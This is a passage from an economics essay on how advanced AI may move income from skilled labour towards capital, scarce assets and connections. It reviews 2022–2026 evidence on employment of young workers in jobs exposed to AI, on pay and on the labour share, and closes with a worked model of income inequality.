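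| K | Labour's share of spending if N stays at 10 | Labour's share of spending if N rises with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is nearly worthless to them, so they spend almost all their money on human services, even though they could live happily without them. In the right-hand column, inventors keep finding new things for machines to make, so people never tire of machine-made goods. Trammell thinks the right-hand column is closer to the truth.

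He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People today spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now. Its share fell because rivals kept inventing other drinks, not because Americans stopped liking Coke.

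Imas replied in the podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (Patel, 2026) that performers are the wrong comparison because the relational sector consists mostly of ordinary services. This is a fair point about the sector's present size, but Trammell says nurses, teachers and hairdressers have kept their jobs because no machine could replace them. If he is right, we can infer little from the survival of these jobs about what customers will choose when a machine can do the work.

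Hubmer's results support Trammell on the recent past. Until the early 1980s, growing demand for labour-intensive products offset the replacement of workers by machines. Equipment prices then fell faster, and the American labour share dropped by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer's explanation depends on capital replacing labour fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of roughly 1.3 to 1.4, higher than most other studies find.

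Things other than people will also stay scarce. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. Mining earns 1.2% of American national income, while arts, entertainment and recreation together earn 1.1%, about half of which is wages. He also lists lawsuits, marketing and military equipment, where buyers want more than their rivals have and so may never have enough.

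His last objection is that attending a concert takes time people could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes twice as enjoyable, people may refuse a concert even when the ticket is free. He compares them to passengers who prefer driverless taxis and would turn down a free ride with a human driver. This argument is more convincing for entertainment than for care, since a patient can watch a film while a nurse changes a dressing.

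### Whether the taste for human service lasts

Nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in most services. Imas suggests measuring this by offering customers the same service at different prices, with and without a person doing a particular task. Even accurate measurements could go out of date. Imas acknowledged to Patel that people may come to see an AI therapist as better than a human one once they are used to it. He doubts this on evolutionary grounds, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. That may be true, but natural selection takes many generations, and AI therapists will improve much sooner.

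Demand for human work will also depend more on the tastes of the richest people. In the example with two families who saved 80% and 40% of their returns, the thriftier family held about 87% of their combined wealth after 50 years. If that family reinvests in machines and has no interest in human service, demand for concerts, tutors and carers will depend mostly on the family with the other 13%. Trammell thinks some rich people already behave like the thriftier family. Rich people can also compete for status by owning a rocket company instead of employing a large household staff.

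Imas answers that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration and ended up spending their money on things like libraries. Trammell thinks this happened largely because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the fortune. Under full automation, the rich could create jobs only through their consumption, because their investments would no longer need workers.

Trammell is more convincing than Imas about the labour share in the distant future, because a few determined savers would be enough to prove him right. But over the next few decades, fortunes will not have had time to become so concentrated and many customers will still prefer a person, so Imas has the stronger case about employment in that period.

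### Many workers or a few stars

A high labour share does not guarantee that most workers do well. If people spend $1 billion on human services, the money could pay 20,000 carers $50,000 each or 20 entertainers $50 million each. Trammell warns, in a piece published by Forethought, that the labour share might stay high only because a few such stars earn so much, while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of national income.

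How widely the income from scarce human work is spread depends a lot on how many customers one worker can serve. A singer can reach millions through recordings, but a carer can bathe only a few patients a day. The past is fairly encouraging, because the gains went to far more people than a few stars. Comin and Mestieri find that as Americans grew richer between 1980 and 2016, their spending moved towards sectors that employ many low- and high-skilled workers. In their model, this shift explains 90% of the rise in low-skilled occupations' share of total wages and 35% of the rise in high-skilled occupations' share. The share of wages going to workers in the middle fell.

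These jobs may not pay well. Even if customers want a person to make their coffee, many people can do the job, so a café only has to pay enough to attract one more barista. If office workers lose their jobs to AI and apply to cafés and care homes, that wage falls. Imas described a similar case to Patel, in which American telephone exchanges replaced their operators with machines between 1920 and 1940, and the operators mostly found other work at lower pay.

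So the reward for relational work depends on what the customer wants. If any human will do, workers are paid for something everybody has. If the customer wants a patient teacher or a skilled nurse, workers are paid for abilities that people largely learn, which contradicts premise 4. If the customer wants one particular chef or therapist, much of the price is for a reputation or a client relationship, which works more like an asset.

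### Jobs for people who are worse at everything

People could also keep paid work in services where customers don't care whether a person or AI provides them. Under Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, workers should do the tasks that require giving up the least valuable other work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that people have limited time and AI has limited computing power, so using AI for one task means not using it for another.

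Suppose AI can use an hour of computing to do $1,000 of medical research or give ten maths lessons. A human tutor can do $1 of research in an hour or give one lesson. AI is better at both, but each AI lesson costs $100 because it uses computing power that could have produced $100 of research. Families will therefore pay the tutor up to $100 for a lesson.

| | Price of an hour of computing | AI lessons in that hour | Most the tutor can charge for a lesson |
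|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| More computers, so extra research is worth less | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| AI also gets better at teaching | $100 | 500 | $0.20 |

The tutor has a comparative advantage in teaching in every row. In the last row, AI is 500 times better than she is at teaching and 1,000 times better at research, so teaching remains her best option, at 20 cents a lesson. Her pay has the same limit as in Restrepo's formula, where a worker earns the value of the computing power she saves.

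Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that she can earn something, but not that she can live on it. The economist Noah Smith, whose argument for well-paid human jobs drew much criticism, clarified in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that he had called such jobs possible, not certain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before cars. It also notes that no economic law requires there to be as many jobs as people who want them. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle would still hold if humans kept only a few tasks, at a fraction of today's wages.

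Even the small wage disappears if employing a person adds too much to a company's costs. If a human lesson costs a school $12 more to arrange than an AI lesson, then in the second row the school would not hire the tutor even if she worked for nothing. Patel expects these extra costs to grow as companies organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read.

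Computing power is expensive for now, which keeps the economy nearer the first row. Patel says that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because improved models have given it more valuable uses. But Trammell pointed out that the value of a given amount of computing power has usually halved about every 18 months.

### Building sites and robots

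Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and builders before they can run AI, so this manual work complements AI. It also depends mostly on learned skill. Strength and steady hands help, but electricians earn more than labourers because of their years of training. High pay for electricians would therefore count against premise 4.

Tradespeople's advantage depends on the pace of construction. If companies start 20 data centres in a year and each needs 500 tradespeople for a year, they create 10,000 jobs. If they start only ten the following year, 5,000 of those jobs disappear, even though the total number of data centres is still growing. Training also takes time, so wages can rise steeply at first and then fall back as apprentices, perhaps including former office workers, qualify.

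Robots could end the shortage permanently, because the owner of a data centre doesn't care whether a human laid the cables. Trammell thinks it much less plausible that people will always be needed to make capital goods than to provide some services. Forethought cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100, but that date is for every occupation, so electrical work could be automated earlier. Builders could also make the work easier for robots by assembling more of each data centre in a factory. Training as an electrician is a reasonable choice for the next few years, but a much riskier one for a 40-year career.

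The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects people to play an important part in gathering data for AI even when good humanoid robots exist, and thinks this could become one of the largest sectors of the economy. He also expects many more people to earn money as subjects in experiments, since regulators will want drugs tested on humans even if they trust a simulation. Organising data takes some skill, but nearly anyone can be a test subject because it requires only a human body.

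### Judgement and responsibility

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work that a staff of about 35 did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when he ran it. He considers deciding what the council should do next a separate and more important question. This kind of judgement is a learned skill that may become more valuable when one person's decisions direct much more work. But in his example, the council would have about ten jobs instead of 35.

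Young economists have learned judgement by doing the work that AI would take over. If employers stop hiring them, experienced economists will face fewer rivals and could earn more for the rest of their careers. Their judgement would still be a skill, but newcomers would have little chance to acquire it, which is similar to what the argument says about assets.

*Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book by three economists who expect the messiest jobs, rather than the hardest, to survive AI. If they are right, a specialist with one very difficult but well-defined task is in more danger than a manager who has to deal with whatever comes up. Managers mostly learn this ability, though schools can't easily teach or test it.

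Taking responsibility for results is a separate service from making good decisions. A client who hires a lawyer wants somebody to answer for mistakes, and the law often requires a licensed person. Capital provides part of the client's protection. If a mistake in a contract costs the client $10 million, a lawyer with $100,000 in savings can't cover the loss, so the client relies on the firm's money or its insurer's. As AI makes legal drafting cheaper, a larger share of the fee may pay for that guarantee and go to the owners of the firm and the insurer. The lawyer still risks her career and reputation, which a company can't do for her.

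Licences reward people for meeting a legal requirement that governments can change. Trammell told Patel that he regards such rules as transitional, since societies that let AI do this work should eventually outcompete those that don't. The transition could be long. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen estimates that the sectors slowest to adjust, including government, health care and universities, make up 40% to 50% of the American economy.

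### Initiative, charm and looks

Cowen thinks the winners will be "AI maniacs", people who use the technology intensively and start things without waiting for instructions. One of his examples is a 15-year-old with terrible school grades who is building a company around AI agents. He expects such people to displace what he calls rule-followers, such as London lawyers and consultants who went to the right universities and now earn £1.5 million or more a year. He guesses that two-thirds of this group could lose their position within 20 to 25 years, though they would still find respectable jobs.

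Initiative is partly skill and partly temperament, because anyone can learn to use AI agents but not everyone has the drive to spend every evening on them. Starting early also brings an advantage that later effort can't easily match, as it does for early shareholders. AI also lets each successful person do more. Cowen mentions a think tank that was advertising for one person to do the work of a whole think tank using AI agents. If that succeeds, initiative will pay very well for a small number of people.

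Cowen also expects charm and appearance to matter more when anyone can get a clever answer from a machine. He says he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and writes fewer books. He predicts in Lichtenberg's report that the "egghead class" will lose status, and that people who lose status will suffer more than others enjoy gaining it.

Looks are largely inherited, but Cowen points out that people can improve them far more than in medieval times, when hardly anyone could get good dental care or a good haircut, so money can partly buy them. Charisma is harder to classify. Cowen says many charismatic people are not especially good-looking, and he has worked at being better in person himself, so he evidently thinks practice helps. Nobody has shown how much it helps people who start with little charm.

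If charm is mostly inborn, premise 4 is wrong that the scarce complements are mainly things other than human abilities, but the people who gain from charm still did little to earn their gains. If people can learn charm, the gains may not last, because they depend on being more charming than one's rivals. Suppose two consultants each spend $5,000 on clothes and coaching to win the same client. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and the money goes to the tailor and the coach.

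Cowen's success in person is also hard to attribute to charm alone. He has written a widely read blog since 2003, and organisers invite him because audiences already know his name. An equally charming economist at the start of a career would need another way to attract an audience.

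## Which workers have gained and lost so far

These theories lead to different predictions. By the end of November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for four years, long enough for economists to start comparing the predictions with what has happened to people's jobs and pay.

| If this is true | We should see |
|---|---|
| Skill is losing value | Pay in skilled jobs exposed to AI falls relative to pay in other jobs |
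| Experience complements AI | Older workers in exposed jobs gain on younger ones, in employment and in pay |
| Owners of assets take the gains | The labour share falls while profits or rents rise, and equally skilled workers drift apart if they have different wealth or connections |
| The cause is something other than AI | Similar changes appear in periods or jobs that AI did not affect |

A job's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Highly exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so anything else that has changed office work since 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

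The predictions also overlap, since employers may hire fewer juniors either because AI does juniors' work or because it makes experienced staff more productive. In the second case, employers should also be paying more for experience. Any general slowdown in hiring also hurts young people most, because many of them don't yet have a job to keep.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths.

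They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. For workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths, employment grew by about 10%.

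The 19% is a relative figure, and far fewer than 19% of young workers lost work. For every 1,000 young workers employed in November 2022, about 570 were in exposed occupations and 430 were in others. By June 2026, the number in exposed occupations had fallen to about 507 and the number in others had risen to about 473, so total employment in this age group fell by about 2%.

Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did young workers in other jobs. So people who had an exposed job when ChatGPT came out were fairly safe, and those who lost out were mainly people a few years younger who wanted one.

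Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 8 to 10 percentage points lower, while the difference for workers over 40 was almost zero. In occupations where working together was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for workers aged 41 to 49 was 2.4 points higher. This is the study's strongest evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would produce this pattern.

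It also gives some support to the idea that experience complements AI. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that depend on knowledge picked up through practice, even after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in jobs that depend on formally taught knowledge, but that result disappeared after the same adjustment.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

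Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. American rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. But the jobs that suffer most when rates rise, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changed the result, though the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

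Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because people can do many exposed jobs from home, and some research suggests that it harms young workers' prospects. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. In the ADP data, a similar adjustment narrows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs only from 18 to 15 percentage points. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do at home, including those of bank tellers and receptionists. The two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently, and it isn't clear which approach is better.

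Education matters more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why graduates' prospects have worsened. If AI can do what colleges teach, comparing only occupations with similar education removes part of AI's effect, so the larger figure is better. If the pandemic disrupted students' education and made them less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is better.

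Workers without degrees have also been affected. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell whether or not the work was highly exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30% have one, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. Experience seems to protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

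Some of the decline since 2020 also reverses a boom. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, it had returned to its 2018–2019 level. The remaining 17 points of the fall came after ChatGPT's release, so the end of the boom cannot fully explain them.

The most serious doubt is about the size of the gap among the youngest workers. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and the smaller figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate what AI caused.

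Research from other countries is also mixed. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR reports that other researchers found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites similar declines in Sweden. But it also cites two studies, by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), that found either no distinct fall in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment after chatbots arrived. In another study it cites, job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. The European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), considers it too early to blame either generative AI or remote work.

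In France, young people in highly exposed jobs are starting fewer permanent contracts and also ending fewer, according to research by Palladino and colleagues that Meng and Chen cite. For example, an employer with 100 young staff that used to hire 30 and lose 30 each year might now hire 25 and lose 25. It would still employ 100 young people, so a count of employees would not show that it hires five fewer each year.

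### The same pattern in earlier recessions

In their November 2026 paper, Meng and Chen asked whether anything similar had happened before generative AI existed. They used US government data on employment by industry to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, both in the 20% of industries most exposed to AI and in all others. They then applied the same classification of industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after them. The table converts their results for 21 states into percentages.

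| Change in employment | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row combines the other four. In the recent period, employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries by 20% for young people and by nearly 5% for older workers. After accounting for the older workers' decline, the extra loss for young people was 16%.

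That loss is almost the same as the losses in two earlier periods, when no employer could have replaced a junior worker with a chatbot. These industries evidently tend to shed young workers when something goes wrong, so the recent decline is much weaker evidence about AI than it seems when viewed alone.

The evidence still has some value, though. In both earlier episodes, exposed industries also cut older workers. Recently they seem to have employed slightly more of them, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The recent decline also happened without a comparable recession. In three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that didn't overlap with the 2008–09 recession, the equivalent figure was nearly always between −8% and +9%. If AI isn't responsible, something else has hurt young people's prospects in these industries about as much as a recession would, while leaving older workers mostly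 unharmed.

Meng and Chen then tested whether AI exposure identifies the affected industries by randomly shuffling the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector. About 12% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the actual labels did. Sector-wide troubles unrelated to AI might therefore explain much of the pattern.

Results from a separate monthly survey of American households are less consistent. The relative loss for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was only about 2% up to June 2025, then averaged 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. Over the later period, the number of young people in those occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by 8%. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation and state, however few people worked there, the loss shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically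 significant.

They also cast some doubt on the finding that employers are mainly hiring less, rather than losing or dismissing more people. Many young workers start and leave a job within the same three months. With these short jobs included, separations account for most of the relative decline in their data, but reduced hiring accounts for more of it when they are left out.

Older workers may also be doing better because they are harder to remove. The extra loss for young workers was about 20% in industries and states with above-median union membership, and 15% in those with less. Meng and Chen made this comparison after seeing their main results and don't treat it as proof. But a seniority rule that makes employers lay off the newest staff first would produce an age gap even if AI did nothing for experienced workers, so an age gap alone can't establish that experience complements AI.

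### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure is only a guess about where AI matters. A more direct test is whether firms that adopt AI change their hiring more than firms that don't.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms to compare employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at other firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into their operations. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to rise, according to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). After six quarters, the ratio of junior to senior employment at adopters had fallen by about 10% relative to the same ratio at other firms.

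AI World notes that the effect was strongest for people with middling educational backgrounds and weaker for those above and below them. If AI only reduced the value of skill, the most highly educated juniors should have lost the most. They may have kept their advantage because they were more able, because employers trusted their universities, or because they had better contacts. The argument that AI shifts rewards from skill to social connections depends on which explanation is right, and the data don't distinguish between them.

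A firm that hires someone to integrate AI has probably decided to reorganise, and might have wanted fewer junior workers for reasons unrelated to AI. The method also misses firms that adopt AI without advertising a job for it.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) measured AI adoption in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so they could have adjusted their staffing quickly.

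Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. This was true even when employers also paid for the chatbots and trained staff to use them. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. This is strong evidence that Danish employers had not replaced juniors with chatbots by the end of 2024.

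It is weaker evidence about AI in general. An employer that doesn't use AI can still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work later, or because its customers have started using AI instead. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's operations. Both results could therefore be right, since Hosseini and Lichtinger may have captured firms that went further in adopting AI, and their data run a year longer.

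AI adoption has also coincided with more junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues (2026), which found that firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. The assistant may make beginners productive enough to be worth hiring, as the early experiments on novices suggested. Meng and Chen also cite Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that firms' demand for workers in an occupation fell when AI could help with more of its work on average, but fell less when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few tasks. Workers can then spend more time on their other tasks.

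### Pay has changed less than employment

The clearest sign that skill is losing its market value would be lower pay in skilled jobs exposed to AI, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed about as much in more exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, at every age.

Average pay can rise even when nobody gets a raise, for example if a firm stops hiring juniors on $50,000 but keeps its seniors on $100,000. The economists therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever the worker's age. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, while older workers' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. We would expect that rise for older hires if experience had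 become more valuable, but the slower pay growth among older workers who stayed suggests the opposite.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in many of the jobs most exposed to AI. An engineer whose employer cut her bonus or gave her fewer shares would look unaffected.

Meng and Chen measured the earnings of new hires who stayed long enough to have a stable job. For workers aged 22 to 24, these earnings rose by about 1% in exposed industries and 5% in others. For workers aged 35 to 44, they rose by 2% and 4%. After adjusting for the difference between industries among older workers, young people's starting pay in exposed industries was 2.7% lower than expected, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

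These results show a fall in employment but not in pay. Azar and colleagues instead found lower wages in highly exposed American jobs, especially for new starters, but no change in employment. Both teams found that people entering exposed jobs have done worse than people already in them, because employers either hire fewer of them or offer them less.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction after two years. This was also true of daily users and people who said they saved a lot of time. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks for the same employer. The employer got more work for the same wage, though the study didn't measure the value of the extra work.

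A small group of Danish chatbot users did gain. People who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, often to jobs in IT support or office administration that don't require a formal qualification. Those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. AI seems to have given these workers expertise they would otherwise have had to train for, which is the opposite of Laine's fear that people without capital will lose their way of rising. But people who adopt a new tool early and change jobs may be unusually ambitious and might have done well anyway.

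Too few chatbot users moved to new occupations to measurably affect average earnings. Compared with non-users, chatbot users had on average moved an extra 4% or so of a full-time job into their latest occupation. If each move raised earnings by 12%, the average user would gain about half a percent, well below what the study could detect.

Pay may have changed so little because employers rarely cut salaries and find it easier to leave posts empty. Opposite effects may also be cancelling out. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay rises in occupations where AI takes over the easy tasks and falls where it takes over the hard ones. If both are happening, average pay across exposed jobs could stay the same while pay in individual occupations diverges.

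Statistics on pay by occupation also miss people who never enter the occupation. Suppose a graduate who would have become an analyst on $60,000 takes a job in a shop on $40,000 because nobody is hiring analysts. She has lost a third of her expected income, but average pay for analysts hasn't changed. A fall in hiring can therefore harm young people as much as a large pay cut.

Freelancers have no salary and agree a new price for each job, so if AI has made a skill less valuable, their earnings should fall before employees' do. Candelon and colleagues reported a 30% drop in demand for translation. If that drop were spread evenly, a translator who used to get ten projects a month at $300 each would now get seven, and her monthly income would fall from $3,000 to $2,100 even if she charged the same price. But Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in wages among freelance programmers and marketers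 on Freelancer.com in the first months after the site introduced its AI writing tool. That period was too early and too short to show the effect of AI that can program well.

### The labour share

Workers' share of American income has reached a record low, so the prediction that owners are taking the gains from AI looks better supported at first. In the nonfarm business sector, the share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A Commerce Department measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all income in the economy. It fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

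Most of this decline happened before generative AI could have caused it. Labor's share of business-sector income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Earlier technology may explain part of the fall, as Hubmer attributed the decline between 1982 and 2007 to cheaper equipment. Rising housing costs can also increase the share that goes to owners.

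The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that labor's share of income hasn't fallen since ChatGPT's release, if we measure it correctly. He leaves out taxes such as customs duties, which the official figure counts as part of output, because businesses collect this money from customers and pass it to the government, so it is income for neither workers nor owners.

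Suppose businesses sell $100 of goods, of which $5 goes to the government in taxes such as customs duties and $53 goes to workers. The official labour share is 53%. The corrected share, which leaves out those taxes, is 53/95, or 55.8%. If the taxes rise to $8 and workers still receive 55.8% of the rest, they get $51.30. The official share drops to 51.3%, though workers and owners divide the remaining money as before. The correction matters because American customs duties have recently surged. By Prakken's measure, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and then stopped falling.

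His data end with the first quarter of 2026, before the official share fell by almost a full percentage point in three months. But that fall doesn't look like the work of AI either. The labour share is

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

so it falls if pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% and output per hour at 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If prices had stayed the same, the labour share would have risen slightly. It fell because prices went up, by about 2% in the quarter if the two official figures for the share are comparable. Workers' pay, after allowing for consumer prices, was falling at an annual rate of 3.3%.

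If firms had been replacing many workers with AI, we would expect output per hour to have grown unusually fast. It grew by 2.2% over the year to the second quarter, close to its average of 2.1% since 1947. Profits did surge, which is consistent with the argument. Crosby cites official figures showing that corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter alone. But higher prices with slow pay growth would also raise profits, and wages may catch up later.

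An effect limited to a few industries might also not show up in national figures. Makridis and Johnston's comparison of industries is more direct evidence that AI can reduce the labour share, though the effect they found began before most firms had generative AI. The record low is therefore consistent with premise 3, that the value lost by skill moves to its complements, but gives it little support.

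### Equal skill, different wealth

If AI shifts rewards from skill to assets and connections, a graduate with savings and well-connected parents should do increasingly better than an equally able graduate without them. This is the argument's most distinctive prediction, because the two would fare alike under most rival theories. For instance, if AI only made experience more valuable, both graduates would suffer equally from having none.

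In a July speech for the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr asked the broader question of whether AI would give more people access to valuable skills or strengthen advantages that a few people already have. The studies of employment and pay described above were not designed to answer that question. They mainly compare workers by age, seniority, education, occupation or use of AI, and don't separate equally skilled people by wealth, family or contacts, so they leave the prediction untested.

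According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) examined which groups and places are most exposed to AI, and which would adapt most easily if they lost jobs to it. Their work shows who might be vulnerable, but it doesn't measure who has already lost. The British simulation by Rockall and colleagues combined people's jobs with their wealth, but it used data from before ChatGPT and compared high earners with low earners instead of people with equal skill.

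A proper test would have to show that the advantage of wealth or connections has grown, and more so where AI matters more. Suppose that before ChatGPT, 70% of well-connected graduates found skilled work within a year, compared with 60% of equally able graduates with weaker connections.

| | Well-connected graduates | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT, all occupations | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
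| Now, exposed occupations | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Now, other occupations | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

In these invented figures, the extra 10 points in exposed occupations are what we would expect if AI made connections more valuable. A gap of 20 points in every row would show only that connections help people find work, as they did long before AI. If both groups had fallen by 15 points in exposed occupations, AI could have made starting a career harder for everybody without making connections more valuable.

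The fall in hiring could make wealth matter more. A graduate whose parents can pay the rent can spend a year looking for a job exposed to AI, take an unpaid placement or return to university, while one without savings has to take whatever work is available. If employers start hiring again, the first graduate may still reach the career that both wanted. But people whose parents support them may also search less hard, so the effect is uncertain.

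Denmark could provide much of the data for such a test. Humlum and Vestergaard already link their survey of chatbot use to records of pay, employers and occupations. They also use Statistics Denmark's register of personal wealth for background information. With measures of ability such as school grades, researchers could compare people who were equally able but not equally rich before ChatGPT arrived. Connections would be harder to measure because no register shows who would recommend whom, though past colleagues and relatives at the same employer might be a rough guide.

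## Inequality, merit and social mobility

Premise 5 is that people hold capital, land and connections more unequally than skill, and that these holdings depend less on merit. The claim about inequality is easiest to check for capital. In the United States, wealth is much more concentrated than income. Home ownership is spread more widely than ownership of company shares, and connections have no agreed unit of measurement. How much a shift in rewards towards assets would change income inequality also depends on whether the owners are the same people whose wages AI reduces.

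### More equal pay, less equal incomes

Suppose each household's income consists of wages and capital income, in thousands of dollars a year. The standard deviation of total income is then

√(W² + K² + 2ρWK)

where W is the standard deviation of wages and K that of capital income. The correlation between them, ρ, is positive if people with high wages also tend to have a lot of capital income.

If W = 40, K = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the sum under the root is 1,600 + 400 + 480 = 2,480, so total income has a standard deviation of about 50. If AI then halves W to 20 and triples K to 60, the sum becomes 400 + 3,600 + 720 = 4,720, and the standard deviation rises to about 69. An economist who looked only at pay would see its spread halve and miss the 38% increase in the spread of total income.

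| Spread of wages | Spread of capital income | Correlation | Spread of total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.3 | 69 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 63 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.8 | 77 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.3 | 41 |

The spread of capital income, K, depends on how much of that income there is and on who owns the assets. If everyone's capital income triples, so does K. But if half of all capital belonged to a fund that paid every household the same amount, K would be 30 instead of 60, and total income would be more equal than before AI.

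Weakening the link between wages and assets has a much smaller effect. With no correlation, the spread of total income is still 63. Bringing it back to 50 would require a correlation of about −0.63, which would mean that most of the best-paid people owned little.

These are gaps in dollars. If average income also grew by 38%, the spread relative to the average would stay the same, and most people would be better off. In the British simulation by Rockall and colleagues, AI similarly narrowed wage inequality and widened wealth inequality.

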